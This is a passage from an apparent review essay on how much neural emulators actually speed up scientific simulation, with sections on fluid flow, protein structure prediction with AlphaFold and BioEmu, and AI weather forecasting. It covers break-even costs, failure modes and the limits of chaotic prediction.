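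Later audits have found similar problems in other fields. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, looked at software that decides where to put material in a load-bearing structure. One network was reported to be 134 times faster than a classical program. This advantage fell to 79 times when both ran on the same machine, to 19 times against an efficient version of the same classical algorithm, and to 3.5 times when the classical program could stop as soon as its design was equally stiff. Of six other methods they reran, two kept their advantage, one lost part of it, one became slower than the program it was compared with, and two had no comparable test.

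A network that replaces only part of a simulator can't save more time than that part takes. If a component uses a fifth of the running time, even an instant replacement makes the whole program only 1.25 times faster. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) examines such a case. The best way to make the component it studied ten times faster was to reorganise the exact calculation to handle the whole grid at once, without machine learning.

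### Do emulators do better on harder flows?

A reasonable objection to all these tests is that they use easy problems, which simulators already solve quickly. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026) give it some support in *Breakeven complexity*. They measured break-even counts, in running time, against a simulator of equal error on the same kind of chip. For a simple two-dimensional flow that takes about 0.04 seconds to simulate, the count was in the hundreds of thousands. For flow past several obstacles, which takes roughly 1,000 times longer to simulate, it was typically a few thousand. The count also fell at higher Reynolds numbers, even though the networks' errors grew.

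Huang and colleagues found the opposite in a porous-rock problem. With 1,000 training simulations, refining the grid from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 raised the break-even count from about 30,000 to about 900,000.

I think these results are consistent, because an emulator offers the most where a simulation has to be detailed to be useful. In the porous-rock problem, the network's error depended mainly on how much training data it had, so a finer grid made the network slower without making it much more accurate, and a coarse simulation could still match the network's accuracy. In the obstacle flow, a coarse simulation was useless, because making the simulator only 10 per cent faster sharply increased its error.

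It is unclear how far this trend continues. The hardest obstacle flows had a Reynolds number of 160, compared with about a million in a turbine. Biferale and Buzzicotti also warn that Kolmogorov flow, a popular two-dimensional test, is much smoother than real turbulence. Eddies a tenth of the size contribute about 100,000 times less to the energy spectrum in Kolmogorov flow, but only about 50 times less in three-dimensional turbulence, where an emulator therefore can't ignore them as safely.

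### Pretrained models

Until recently, most emulators handled one equation and a narrow range of conditions. Developers now train large models on many kinds of flow, then adapt them to a new problem with a little extra data. Public collections of simulations such as The Well make this easier. One of these models, Walrus, was released in 2025 and has 1.3 billion parameters. The compute used in training adds least to each simulation when thousands of users share one model.

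So far, the savings for each user look modest. Even without counting the compute used for pretraining, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pretrained models. On the obstacle flows, several pretrained models had the lowest errors, but a Fourier neural operator trained from scratch used the least compute overall at the largest budget. HalfWalrus, a model from the Walrus project, took longer per prediction than an equally accurate simulation on two of the three simpler problems, so on those two it could never make up for the compute used to train it.

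Pretrained models also drift. They repeatedly predict a short step ahead and take their own output as the next input, so small errors build up and push the model into states unlike its training data. *Solver-as-Teacher* (Wei, Li and Thuerey, 2026) reduces this drift by letting the model run on its own during training while a simulator computes what should have followed each state the model reaches. This method gave the lowest error after 50 steps in 23 of 24 tests, and cut the error by 29 to 90 per cent compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But the simulator has to run throughout the extra training, so a contained system that received only the pretrained model, and had no spare compute for simulation, could not adapt it this way.

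### Where the speed-up survives

Emulators have succeeded most clearly in car design. A design team wants to compare thousands of similar shapes, can tolerate a moderate error in the early stages, and may need only the pressure on the surface. To get that pressure, a simulator has to compute the airflow throughout a large volume and repeat the calculation until the flow settles. Huang and Stuart's network predicts the surface values directly, with an average error of 12 to 13.5 per cent. A simulation with a similar error needed 22 million cells and half an hour on 256 processor cores.

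Building such an emulator takes a lot of simulation. *DrivAerStar* (2025) provides 12,000 simulated cars as training data and reports that networks trained on them need orders of magnitude less computation. The data are public, so a car company that uses them only has to train the network. For racing cars, *Faster by Design* (2026), which uses simulations checked by experts at the manufacturer Dallara, judges its network accurate enough for early-stage design. Limiting the network to that stage is sensible, because the average error can hide bad failures. Huang and Stuart's worst case, for example, was an unusually tall car. *CarBench* (2025) notes that these errors are measured against a simulation, which has its own errors relative to a real car.

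The other promising use is predicting statistics, such as the average drag or the typical size of gusts, instead of the exact flow. In strong turbulence, tiny disturbances, even the random motion of molecules, can grow to the size of the largest eddies in the time those eddies take to turn a few times. So no simulator can predict the exact flow for long, and an emulator that got all the statistics right would lose very little by not predicting it. Biferale and Buzzicotti argue that generative models suit this use, since they produce many plausible flows rather than one prediction.

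The evidence for a speed-up here is weaker than for cars. Networks usually learn by minimising the average squared error, which depends mostly on the large, slow eddies that are easy to learn. Turbulence also produces rare, violent events, with accelerations 50 or 60 standard deviations from the mean, and a model can match the average energy at every scale but still get these events badly wrong. Biferale and Buzzicotti say that no learned model can yet generate a satisfactory three-dimensional turbulent flow with billions of grid points, and that solving the Navier–Stokes equations is still the only fully reliable way to get one. Part of the problem is that nobody has even a few thousand independent samples of that size to train on.

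## Predicting a protein's structure without simulating its folding

Physicists lack even a few thousand samples of a large turbulent flow, but biologists have measured protein structures for decades, and a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, now holds more than 250,000 of them. Neural networks trained on this archive can usually predict the main shape of a natural protein without simulating how it folds. In *Expanding Protein Structure Prediction into Conformational State Space*, Chakravarty, Miller and colleagues (2026) consider predicting the main shape a largely solved problem. It has proved harder to predict how often a protein takes its less common shapes, how fast it moves between them, and what happens when someone alters it.

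### Levinthal's count

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading a protein's sequence from DNA is easy, but measuring its shape can take a laboratory months.

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein chain has too many possible shapes to find the right one by trying them all. If each of 100 residues can take three states, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Trying them all at 10¹³ per second would take about 10²⁷ years, yet many small proteins fold in milliseconds or less. This puzzle became known as Levinthal's paradox.

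Proteins avoid a blind search because partly folded shapes that bring the right residues together tend to have lower energy. Random jostling therefore carries the chain towards the folded shape, and it visits only a tiny fraction of the possibilities on the way. A simulation follows the forces, so it doesn't try every shape either. Simulating a millisecond takes about 10¹² steps. Levinthal's number is more than 10³⁵ times larger, so it is a very poor guide to how much computation a prediction needs.

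In simplified models of proteins, finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, so there may be sequences for which no method finds it quickly. But evolution tends to eliminate proteins that don't fold reliably, so natural proteins are unlikely to be among those sequences.

### What a folding simulation costs

The atom-by-atom simulation described in the first section is usually called molecular dynamics. In *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning*, Lewis, Hempel and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computing time it takes for 12 small proteins that fold unusually fast. D. E. Shaw Research had simulated these proteins on Anton, a supercomputer built for the purpose, for long enough to see each one fold and unfold about ten times. On an ordinary GPU, the same simulations would take from 2,000 hours for Chignolin, which has only ten residues, to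 more than 100,000 hours for NTL9. Most proteins are larger and fold more slowly, so simulating them this way would take even longer.

The results also depend on the force field, the set of formulas that approximates the forces between atoms. Lewis and colleagues simulated complexin II, a flexible protein from nerve cells, with two standard force fields. One made it rigid and compact, while the other tended to break up helices that experiments had found. Both simulations were probably too short for their results to stabilize, which may explain some of the disagreement. Still, a network that matches a simulation perfectly also reproduces the errors in the simulation's force field.

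### What AlphaFold uses instead

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known structure predictor. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules. Both start from evolution. The steps are roughly these:

1. A search program finds sequences of related proteins, mostly from other species, and lines them up so that matching residues share a column.
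2. The network looks for columns that change together. If a mutation makes one residue larger, a residue that touches it may have to become smaller for the protein to keep working. Two residues that tend to change together are therefore probably in contact, even if they are far apart along the chain.
3. The network keeps an estimate of how every pair of residues is placed and revises it repeatedly. In doing so it compares residues three at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.
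4. It converts these estimates into positions for the atoms. AlphaFold 3 does this by diffusion, which starts from random positions and removes the randomness in stages.

AlphaFold predicts a protein's final structure without simulating how it folds. It can do this because it was trained on final structures, which laboratories recorded after real proteins had folded. The half-finished arrangements in the stages of its last step are not shapes that the protein passes through as it folds.

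*AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026) measured how much AlphaFold 3 relies on related sequences, using 400 proteins whose structures entered the archive after the network's training data ended. It scored the predictions by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is usually above 0.5 when two structures have the same overall fold. The average score was 0.94 with related sequences and 0.54 without them.

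The network needed only a few related sequences, but they had to be varied. It still did well when Feldman and Skolnick removed 99 per cent of the related sequences, leaving about 47 per protein. Ten related sequences picked at random brought the accuracy close to normal, but ten that were nearly identical to the target hardly helped. Sequences from unrelated proteins were useless. This shortcut is therefore much less reliable for a protein with no known relatives.

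Another approach does much of the comparison between sequences during training. Biohub (2026), a research organisation, trained a language model called ESMC on about 2.8 billion protein sequences, hypothesising that it would learn the rules of folding. The tests described below suggest that these rules are hard to learn from sequence data, though they cover earlier systems.

### BioEmu and the range of shapes

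A folded protein keeps moving. Some drugs bind in pockets that are open only part of the time, and a single predicted structure may not show those pockets. Measuring how often a protein takes each shape requires a simulation long enough to visit all the important shapes many times, and most of the compute is spent simulating the time between rare changes.

BioEmu, a network from Microsoft Research, avoids the wait by generating each shape independently. Lewis and colleagues trained it first on structures that AlphaFold had predicted, then on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics covering thousands of proteins, and finally on about 500,000 laboratory measurements of how stable proteins are. A researcher supplies a protein's sequence, which part of AlphaFold 2 processes once. A diffusion model then generates as many structures as the researcher wants, removing noise in 30 to 50 steps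 for each.

BioEmu generated 10,000 structures in less than a GPU-minute for Chignolin and in about a GPU-hour for the largest of the fast-folding proteins. This is four to five orders of magnitude less GPU time than the simulations took. The gap would be somewhat smaller at equal accuracy, since a shorter simulation might have matched BioEmu's. But a simulation just long enough for a protein to fold and unfold once would still take about a tenth as long as the full run, so BioEmu would be at least 1,000 times faster. The strongest competitors may be simulations that use learned forces between groups of atoms. Lewis and colleagues estimate that these could reduce simulation time by two to three orders of magnitude, though they are still in development. If they work as hoped, BioEmu would be 10 to 1,000 times faster than they are.

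At one GPU-day per microsecond, which is faster than the rate Jing and colleagues give, the 200 milliseconds of training simulations would take 200,000 GPU-days, or 4.8 million GPU-hours. If a thorough simulation of one more protein takes between 2,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, BioEmu would have to replace simulations of somewhere between about 50 and 2,400 proteins to save that much compute. This rough estimate leaves out the compute for training the networks and all the laboratory work. Even so, humans alone have genes for about 20,000 proteins, so BioEmu could save many times the compute used for its training simulations.

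### What an error of one kilocalorie means

Lewis and colleagues report that BioEmu's errors in free energy are typically about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). Free energy determines how often a protein takes one shape rather than another. For two shapes A and B whose free energies differ by ΔG = G(A) − G(B), the ratio of the time spent in each is

p(A) / p(B) = exp(−ΔG / RT)

where R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, RT is about 0.6 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol therefore changes the ratio by a factor of exp(1/0.6), or about 5.

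If a protein spends equal time in two shapes, a prediction with this error would give one of them about 84 per cent of the time and the other 16 per cent. For a shape that the protein takes 1 per cent of the time, it might predict 5 per cent or 0.2 per cent. This accuracy is good enough to tell common shapes from rare ones, but poor for comparing two drugs whose binding strengths differ by a factor of three.

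The error varied widely among the 12 fast-folding proteins, from 0.30 kcal/mol (a factor of less than 2) to 1.63 kcal/mol (a factor of about 15). The overall average of 0.74 kcal/mol is about as large as the differences between force fields, so matching one force field more closely would not necessarily bring the predictions closer to reality.

Lewis and colleagues tested the network on each of these 12 proteins in turn, using a separate version trained on the other 11. The predictions closely matched the simulations, including some half-folded shapes, so the network had learned something about folding that carries over to other proteins. In a separate test on proteins with large moving parts, BioEmu reproduced 83 per cent of the shapes known from experiments. For proteins with a pocket that opens to admit a small molecule, it reproduced the shape with the pocket in 86 per cent of cases but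 the shape without it in only 56 per cent, perhaps because the archive often has many structures of a protein with something bound and only one or two without.

Jing and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, including BioEmu, and concluded that no method could yet accurately reproduce free energies for proteins outside its training set. They also warned that a network's uncertainty about a protein's shape can look like real flexibility. BioEmu's results are consistent with their conclusion about free energies if "accurately" means much better than a factor of five.

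### BioEmu2 and motion over time

The first BioEmu handles one protein chain at 300 kelvin, and its output has no order in time, so it can't show how fast anything happens. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that also covers groups of proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. Given a structure and a length of time, the new model generates a structure the molecule might have reached by then. Repeating this from each new structure produces a trajectory.

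Each jump takes the same amount of compute whether it covers a nanosecond or several microseconds. A jump of 5 microseconds replaces about five billion one-femtosecond steps. Random collisions gradually make a molecule's shape independent of its starting structure, so the designers built BioEmu2's network to ignore that structure over very long intervals and draw from the overall range of shapes.

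Gastegger and colleagues compared its motion with molecular dynamics for 78 systems. They measured how quickly slow movements lost correlation with their earlier state over 100 nanoseconds. For most systems, the gap between its rate and the simulations' was no larger than the gap between two halves of the simulation data. A hundred jumps of one nanosecond did about as well as a single jump of 100 nanoseconds. Unlike the fluid emulators in the previous section, it showed no clear sign of drifting over repeated steps, possibly because the same random collisions also erase small errors.

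The speed makes very long runs possible. In one test, PUMA, a protein fragment with no fixed shape on its own, started outside the groove on the protein MCL-1 where it normally binds. BioEmu2 generated 500 trajectories of 6.5 milliseconds each, or more than three seconds of simulated time in total. At one GPU-day per microsecond, molecular dynamics would need about 9,000 GPU-years to cover the same time. The fragment ended up correctly bound in 78 per cent of the trajectories, and in about three quarters of those it first formed a helix in the wrong position or shape.

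In another test, the enzyme adenylate kinase closed around its two target molecules within 50 microseconds in about 40 per cent of runs. It never closed when those molecules were absent.

Both results are plausible, but nobody has shown that the timings or routes are right. Nearly all the training data on motion came from simulations of a microsecond or less. The longest jumps in the PUMA test were therefore longer than those simulations, and the whole trajectories were thousands of times longer. Gastegger and colleagues advise treating predictions of slow processes as "qualitative hypotheses" until someone tests them.

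BioEmu2 also has failures on shorter timescales and in its range of shapes:

- For proteins and protein complexes, it finds only about half as many distinct states as an equally large sample from molecular dynamics. The reported free-energy errors of 0.7 to 1.2 kcal/mol apply to the states it does find, so they leave out its most serious misses.
- The first BioEmu is still better for single proteins, probably because its training included the stability measurements.
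- Some motions are too fast, and the energy barriers between shapes are often slightly too low.
- Without corrections, 70 per cent of its structures for single DNA molecules had colliding atoms or distorted bonds. Adding geometric penalties while the structure forms cut this to 1.4 per cent.

Predicting the structure of a large complex sometimes requires experimental data. For one complex of 4,020 residues, the predicted atoms were typically 71 ångströms out of place (an ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom), which made the prediction worthless. When the researchers specified a single pair of residues that touch, the error fell to 5 ångströms. One measurement could supply that contact, which more compute might not have found.

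### Have structure predictors learned physics?

A network could predict the structures of natural proteins well either because it has learned how atoms attract and repel one another or because it recognises families of proteins. To distinguish these explanations, researchers alter a protein so that the forces between its atoms change a lot but it still resembles its family.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, studied CDK2, an enzyme that binds the energy-carrying molecule ATP. They identified the 11 residues whose side chains touch ATP and replaced all of them in three different ways. They then used AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks to predict where ATP would bind, and checked the predictions with physical simulations.

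| The 11 residues | Time ATP stays bound in simulation | Predictions of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | ATP in its usual place |
| All glycine, the smallest residue | 42% | ATP in its usual place |
| All phenylalanine, a bulky, oily residue | 0% | Two leave ATP fully inside the site; the others move it but keep it nearby |
| Residues with opposite properties | 0% | ATP still in the original site |

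The glycine test, which gets the most attention, is weaker evidence than it seems. ATP also touches the protein's backbone, which glycine leaves in place, so ATP may well stay bound for much of the time. The other two tests are stronger evidence against the networks, because several predicted that ATP would occupy space already filled by other atoms, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 with ATP was in the networks' training data, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, an enzyme with an inhibitor that was not in that data. Three of the four networks still left the inhibitor in place after every change. They also tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. Among its most confident predictions, 78 per cent had the small molecule in the right position before any changes, and between 42 and 52 per cent still had it there after the changes removed the binding site.

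The networks did respond to some changes. When the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with groups carrying a total charge of +3, AlphaFold 3 and one other network placed the altered molecule partly outside the binding site. Another network, Chai-1, placed a sugar outside its binding site after the researchers added a single methyl group, a small cluster of atoms that obstructs binding. But in simulation the sugar still stayed bound 81 per cent of the time, so a strong response isn't necessarily correct.

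In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced up to 70 per cent of the residues across 200 whole proteins. They chose the most disruptive substitutions, such as a large residue that attracts water in place of a small one that repels it. With 40 per cent of residues replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the original fold for single-chain proteins. With 20 per cent replaced, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction.

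Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, so their true shapes are unknown. Some may have kept their original shapes after the milder changes, but it is hard to believe that most would after a 40 per cent change. Feldman and colleagues also tested ESMFold, which uses a language model instead of a set of related sequences. Its predictions changed after much smaller alterations, but it is less accurate on ordinary proteins, and nobody knows whether the new shapes it predicted were right.

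The dependence on related sequences probably explains much of why AlphaFold's predictions change so little when a protein is mutated. A search with an altered sequence may return nearly the same relatives, so most of the network's input stays the same. Feldman and Skolnick found that disruptive mutations caused little change in the early stages of AlphaFold 3. Large changes appeared only in the later stage that reconciles the estimates for pairs of residues, and only after more than 40 per cent of the sequence had changed. When they removed the related sequences, the predictions broke down at 10 per cent.

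Feldman and Skolnick also copied the internal pair estimates from a nearly perfect prediction into the network as it processed unrelated proteins that it had predicted badly. Its predicted distances became much more certain. This is partly to be expected, because the network calculates the distances from those estimates, but it also shows that no later step checks whether the estimates suit the protein. The researchers conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced fold-recognition system, which matches a sequence to a known type of fold.

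Proteins with two different folds can test AlphaFold without artificial mutations. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues collected 92 proteins that switch between two measured folds in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024). AlphaFold 3 predicted both folds for only seven, even though most of the pairs were probably in its training data. AlphaFold 3 and several versions of AlphaFold 2 together predicted both folds for 32, after generating more than 280,000 structures. They succeeded with one of seven proteins outside the training data.

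AlphaFold's training rewards a single correct structure, so failing to produce a second one doesn't prove that it has learned no physics. Its confidence scores are stronger evidence that it hasn't learned the energies. A network that had learned them should give the lower-energy fold a higher score, but AlphaFold 2 did so only half the time, no better than chance.

### Useful without modelling forces

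An emulator can give the right answer without representing the forces that produce it. On ordinary complexes, AlphaFold 3 is more accurate than some physics-based methods. Masters and colleagues cite a standard test in which the programs were given the location of the binding site. AlphaFold 3 placed more than 93 per cent of small molecules correctly, compared with about 60 per cent for AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that scores positions with physical formulas. Masters and colleagues still consider the networks' predictions useful starting points for research, and Feldman and colleagues call AlphaFold 3's accuracy on stable natural proteins remarkable.

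This is a good defence of using AlphaFold for natural proteins, which is what most biologists want it for. The defence is weaker for designing a new protein or predicting what a mutation does, because these tasks fall further outside the network's training data, and its confidence score may not reveal the problem.

Even then, the obstacle may be a lack of data rather than a need to simulate. BioEmu predicts how single mutations change a protein's stability with an average error below 0.8 kcal/mol and a correlation with experiment of just over 0.6. It could learn this because laboratories had measured hundreds of thousands of mutants. However, those mutants came from only 361 proteins, and BioEmu did best on proteins similar to them.

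### Which protein questions have a shortcut

Protein folding is a common example in arguments about what a superintelligence could work out, but "predicting proteins" can mean several tasks of very different difficulty.

| Question | Best current approach |
|---|---|
| Main shape of a natural protein with varied relatives | A network, in seconds or minutes |
| Main shape of a protein with no known relatives | A network for a first guess, then experiment |
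| How often a small protein takes each of its common shapes | A network, to within a factor of about five |
| Effect of one mutation on a small protein's stability | A network for a rough ranking, then experiment |
| Whether a molecule still binds after changes to its binding site | Simulation or experiment |
| Speed of changes that take much longer than a microsecond | Long simulation or experiment; networks can suggest routes |
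| Effects of acidity, salts or a surrounding membrane | Simulation or experiment |

Lewis and colleagues expect molecular dynamics to remain useful alongside emulators, but mainly for producing training data and checking predictions. A researcher can also combine the two by generating a range of shapes with BioEmu and starting short simulations from each, which avoids much of the waiting while still calculating the forces.

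Some questions in the table need information that the usual predictors don't take as input. The flu virus, for example, has a protein channel called M2 that tends to open in acidic surroundings. Its sequence is the same whether open or closed, so a network given only the sequence can't predict which shape the channel will have. A simulation can include the acidity, but if two force fields give different results, someone has to measure the channel itself.

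## Forecasting chaotic weather from coarse data

Weather forecasts also depend on measurement, because they must start from the current weather. Neural networks now produce global forecasts every day, and by most metrics they are more accurate than the physics-based models that forecasters have relied on for decades. Meteorologists long doubted that anyone could learn to forecast from past weather alone. Recent experiments suggest that the networks succeed partly because their training data leave out fine detail.

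### Two ways to make a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading physics-based models. Each forecast begins with an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), this estimate comes from four-dimensional variational data assimilation, which combines an earlier short-range forecast with new observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft. In effect, it searches for the starting state from which the model best matches all the observations over several hours. The model then calculates the weather from that state in many small time steps.

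Because the starting state is uncertain, ECMWF runs an ensemble, a set of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If 15 of the 50 predict rain, the chance of rain is about 30 per cent.

An AI weather model takes a few large steps instead. It is a network f̂ that takes the state of the atmosphere x at time t and predicts the state some hours later:

x(t + Δt) = f̂(x(t))

The time step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. A ten-day forecast with 6-hour steps needs 40 passes, each after the first starting from the output of the previous one.

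Most of these networks learn from about 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. Much of the atmosphere has no instruments in it, so ECMWF fills the gaps with a physics model, which it keeps correcting with observations from each period. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives the model's grid spacing as 31 kilometres. A network trained on ERA5 may contain no equations of motion, but it learns from data that those equations helped to produce. ERA5 is public, so developers don't have to repeat the computation behind it. Its successor, ERA6, will have a 14-kilometre grid, and ECMWF expects to publish the first part in late 2027.

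Forecasting may not need the physics model. ECMWF is testing a network called AI-DOP that was trained only on observations. It processes the latest 30 hours of observations in 6-hour blocks, then forecasts without a physics-based starting state. AI-DOP is still a prototype, and ECMWF's operational AI models depend on the physics model for their training data and starting states.

### What a forecast costs

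ECMWF (2025) put its first AI model, AIFS, into daily use alongside its physics model on 25 February 2025, and added an ensemble version, AIFS ENS, later that year. NOAA, the US agency that forecasts the weather, launched its own AI models in December 2025.

ECMWF reports that AIFS ENS produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics model and uses about 1,000 times less energy. One forecast takes less than a minute on a single GPU, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*. TechSpot reports that a 16-day forecast from NOAA's main AI model takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3 per cent of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart.

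The AI forecasts are also generally more accurate. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) reports improvements of up to 25 per cent over the physics ensemble, which is still better at predicting wind speed near the ground. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that, in early results, NOAA's AI ensemble stayed useful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the physics one.

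These comparisons are much fairer than most of those McGreivy and Hakim found for fluids, because the faster method is usually at least as accurate and experts have spent decades improving the physics model it is compared with. However, AIFS ENS has a grid spacing of about 30 kilometres, while the physics ensemble's is about 9. By the cube rule in the first section, a physics model with a 30-kilometre grid would need about 37 times less computation, which would reduce the factor of 1,000 to about 27. Energy use is also only a rough guide to the number of operations, because chips differ in how much energy they use per operation.

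Whether to make the grid correction depends on what the user needs. A 30-kilometre physics forecast would be less accurate, so someone interested in large weather patterns gets the full saving. But for rainfall in one Alpine valley, the learned forecast isn't equivalent to the finer physics forecast. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Both ensembles underpredicted the peak, AIFS ENS apparently by more, and Lang and Magnusson think its coarser grid is a likely reason.

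The published savings don't include the computation used for training. That probably matters little to a forecasting centre, because AIFS ENS makes 51 forecasts per run, so even one run a day spreads the training over more than 18,000 forecasts a year. They also leave out the computation needed to estimate the starting state. A contained system would have to make that estimate itself or get it from somebody else.

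### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every two days, an initial error ε grows to ε × 2^(t/2) after t days. Each thousandfold reduction in the initial error therefore extends the forecast by about 20 days, the time the error takes to double ten times (2¹⁰ = 1,024). By this arithmetic, long forecasts are difficult, but there is no fixed limit on their length.

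In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made a stronger claim. Errors in small features, such as the gusts inside a thundercloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger features. Suppose an error takes time T to spread from features half the size of the largest weather systems to the largest systems themselves, and that each doubling of size takes a fraction r of the time that the next one takes. An error that starts in infinitely small features then reaches the largest ones after

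T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

which is finite if r is less than 1. In the kind of turbulence Lorenz had in mind, an eddy half the size turns over in about 0.63 of the time (2^(−2/3)). If T is five days, a figure chosen for the arithmetic, the total is 13.5 days. Each time forecasters halve the size of the smallest features they can measure perfectly, they gain five days the first time, about three the second, and only about 70 minutes the eleventh.

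If small eddies turned over no faster than large ones, r would be 1 and there would be no limit. Meteorologists still debate how much Lorenz's argument matters for the real atmosphere. Kieu (2024) notes in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* that, in practice, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns lose their value after about two weeks. Kieu gives much shorter ranges for rain from small storm systems (one to two days) and for the strength of a tropical cyclone after it peaks (one to three days).

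Averages can stay predictable for longer than the weather on a particular day. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead. At that range, forecasters usually try to predict whether a week will be warmer or wetter than normal.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI weather models reproduce the butterfly effect. They use the term for Lorenz's stronger claim, although people often use it for any kind of chaos. They ran each model from groups of slightly different starting states, then repeated the test with smaller and smaller differences.

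In the physics models, the smallest differences in the starting state grew fastest, by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking them further added little forecast time. In the networks trained on ERA5, differences grew at the same rate whatever their size. The networks are therefore chaotic only in the sense of the first calculation above. If the real atmosphere behaved as they do, every thousandfold improvement in the starting state would add the same number of days to the forecast.

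Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, looked for the rapid early growth in four newer models designed to produce ensembles. They conclude that these models struggle to reproduce it, but their evidence is limited because they used a single starting date and, in three of the models, the small-scale differences were already about as large as they could get when the forecast began. Only NeuralGCM, which combines a physics model with a network, started with differences small enough to test for rapid growth, and those differences did not grow as expected.

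Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase detail. When heat spreads along a metal bar, for example, a temperature ripple with wavenumber k (higher for finer ripples) is multiplied by exp(−κk²t) after time t, where κ depends on the metal. Running the process backwards means multiplying the ripple, and any error in it, by exp(κk²t). A ripple ten times finer has an exponent 100 times larger, so errors in the finest ripples soon swamp the calculation.

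A network trained on ERA5 nevertheless predicted past weather with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. To measure accuracy, forecasters subtract the normal value for the date from both the prediction and the real weather, then correlate the patterns that remain. They usually count a forecast as useful while the correlation stays above 0.6.

### Experiments on a miniature atmosphere

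To find out why the networks behave this way, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates a few features of the atmosphere. It has eight slow variables arranged in a ring, which represent large weather patterns, and 32 fast variables attached to each, which represent small-scale processes. With the settings they chose, each slow variable follows

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of its 32 fast variables)

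The first term passes energy between neighbours, the second is friction, and the 20 is a constant push. The fast variables obey similar equations but change about ten times faster.

In this system, unlike in the real atmosphere, the researchers could choose exactly how much detail each network received. They trained 12 networks with the same design, half to predict the future and half to predict the past. Some received only the slow variables and others received all 264. The researchers also varied the time step from the simulator's own, equivalent to about 36 minutes of real weather, to ten times that, about six hours.

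| What the network learned from | Forecasts of the slow variables | Growth of small errors | Predicting the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow variables only, 6-hour steps | Most accurate | Slow, at the same rate for every size | Works, but less well than forecasting |
| All variables, 36-minute steps | Errors about 7 times larger | Fast, and fastest for the smallest errors | Breaks down, as in a simulation |

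The network with complete data behaved much more like the real system than the network with coarse data did, but it was much worse at forecasting the slow variables. In the network with coarse data, errors in those variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the real system.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Pangu-Weather, an AI model released in four versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version, run continuously, did so for only 2.0 days. The growth of small errors in the 1-hour version looked much more like the butterfly effect.

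Taken alone, the Pangu-Weather result has a simpler explanation. The 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version, and each step adds error. Kieu had already found in 2024 that a small network forecast better with one big step than with many small ones. The 1-hour version also became physically unrealistic near the poles and produced too much fine-scale variation, so its own instability probably caused some of its fast error growth.

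The Lorenz 96 experiments help separate the two explanations. Networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so taking more steps was not enough to produce the butterfly effect. The network with complete data also reproduced the real system's rate of error growth fairly well, which would be unlikely if its errors were just accumulated mistakes. However, the Lorenz 96 model has only 264 variables, and nobody has run the equivalent test on the real atmosphere because ERA5 leaves out most of the small scales.

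### How a network can benefit from missing detail

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace all three results to the coarseness of the training data. Small, fast processes have a fairly regular average effect on large weather patterns. They also pass on their errors, which grow quickly. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect without representing the processes that generate the errors.

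For example, when warm, moist air sits under cold air, thunderstorms tend to form and carry heat upwards. A network can predict how the region's temperature will change without predicting where each storm cloud will appear, because it can learn what usually happens from the many similar situations in ERA5. A physics model with a coarse grid has to use a hand-written formula for the storms, and these formulas are a major source of error. A physics model with a fine grid can calculate the storms directly, but small errors in individual clouds then grow and spread.

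The network's rule resembles the coarse rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for automata, except that it is approximate. It is useful because the detail it drops has a fairly regular effect on the quantities that forecasters want. Hassanzadeh and colleagues use this to explain why learned forecasts work as well as they do. They don't claim that it explains why AI models beat physics models, since that also depends on how good the physics models' formulas are.

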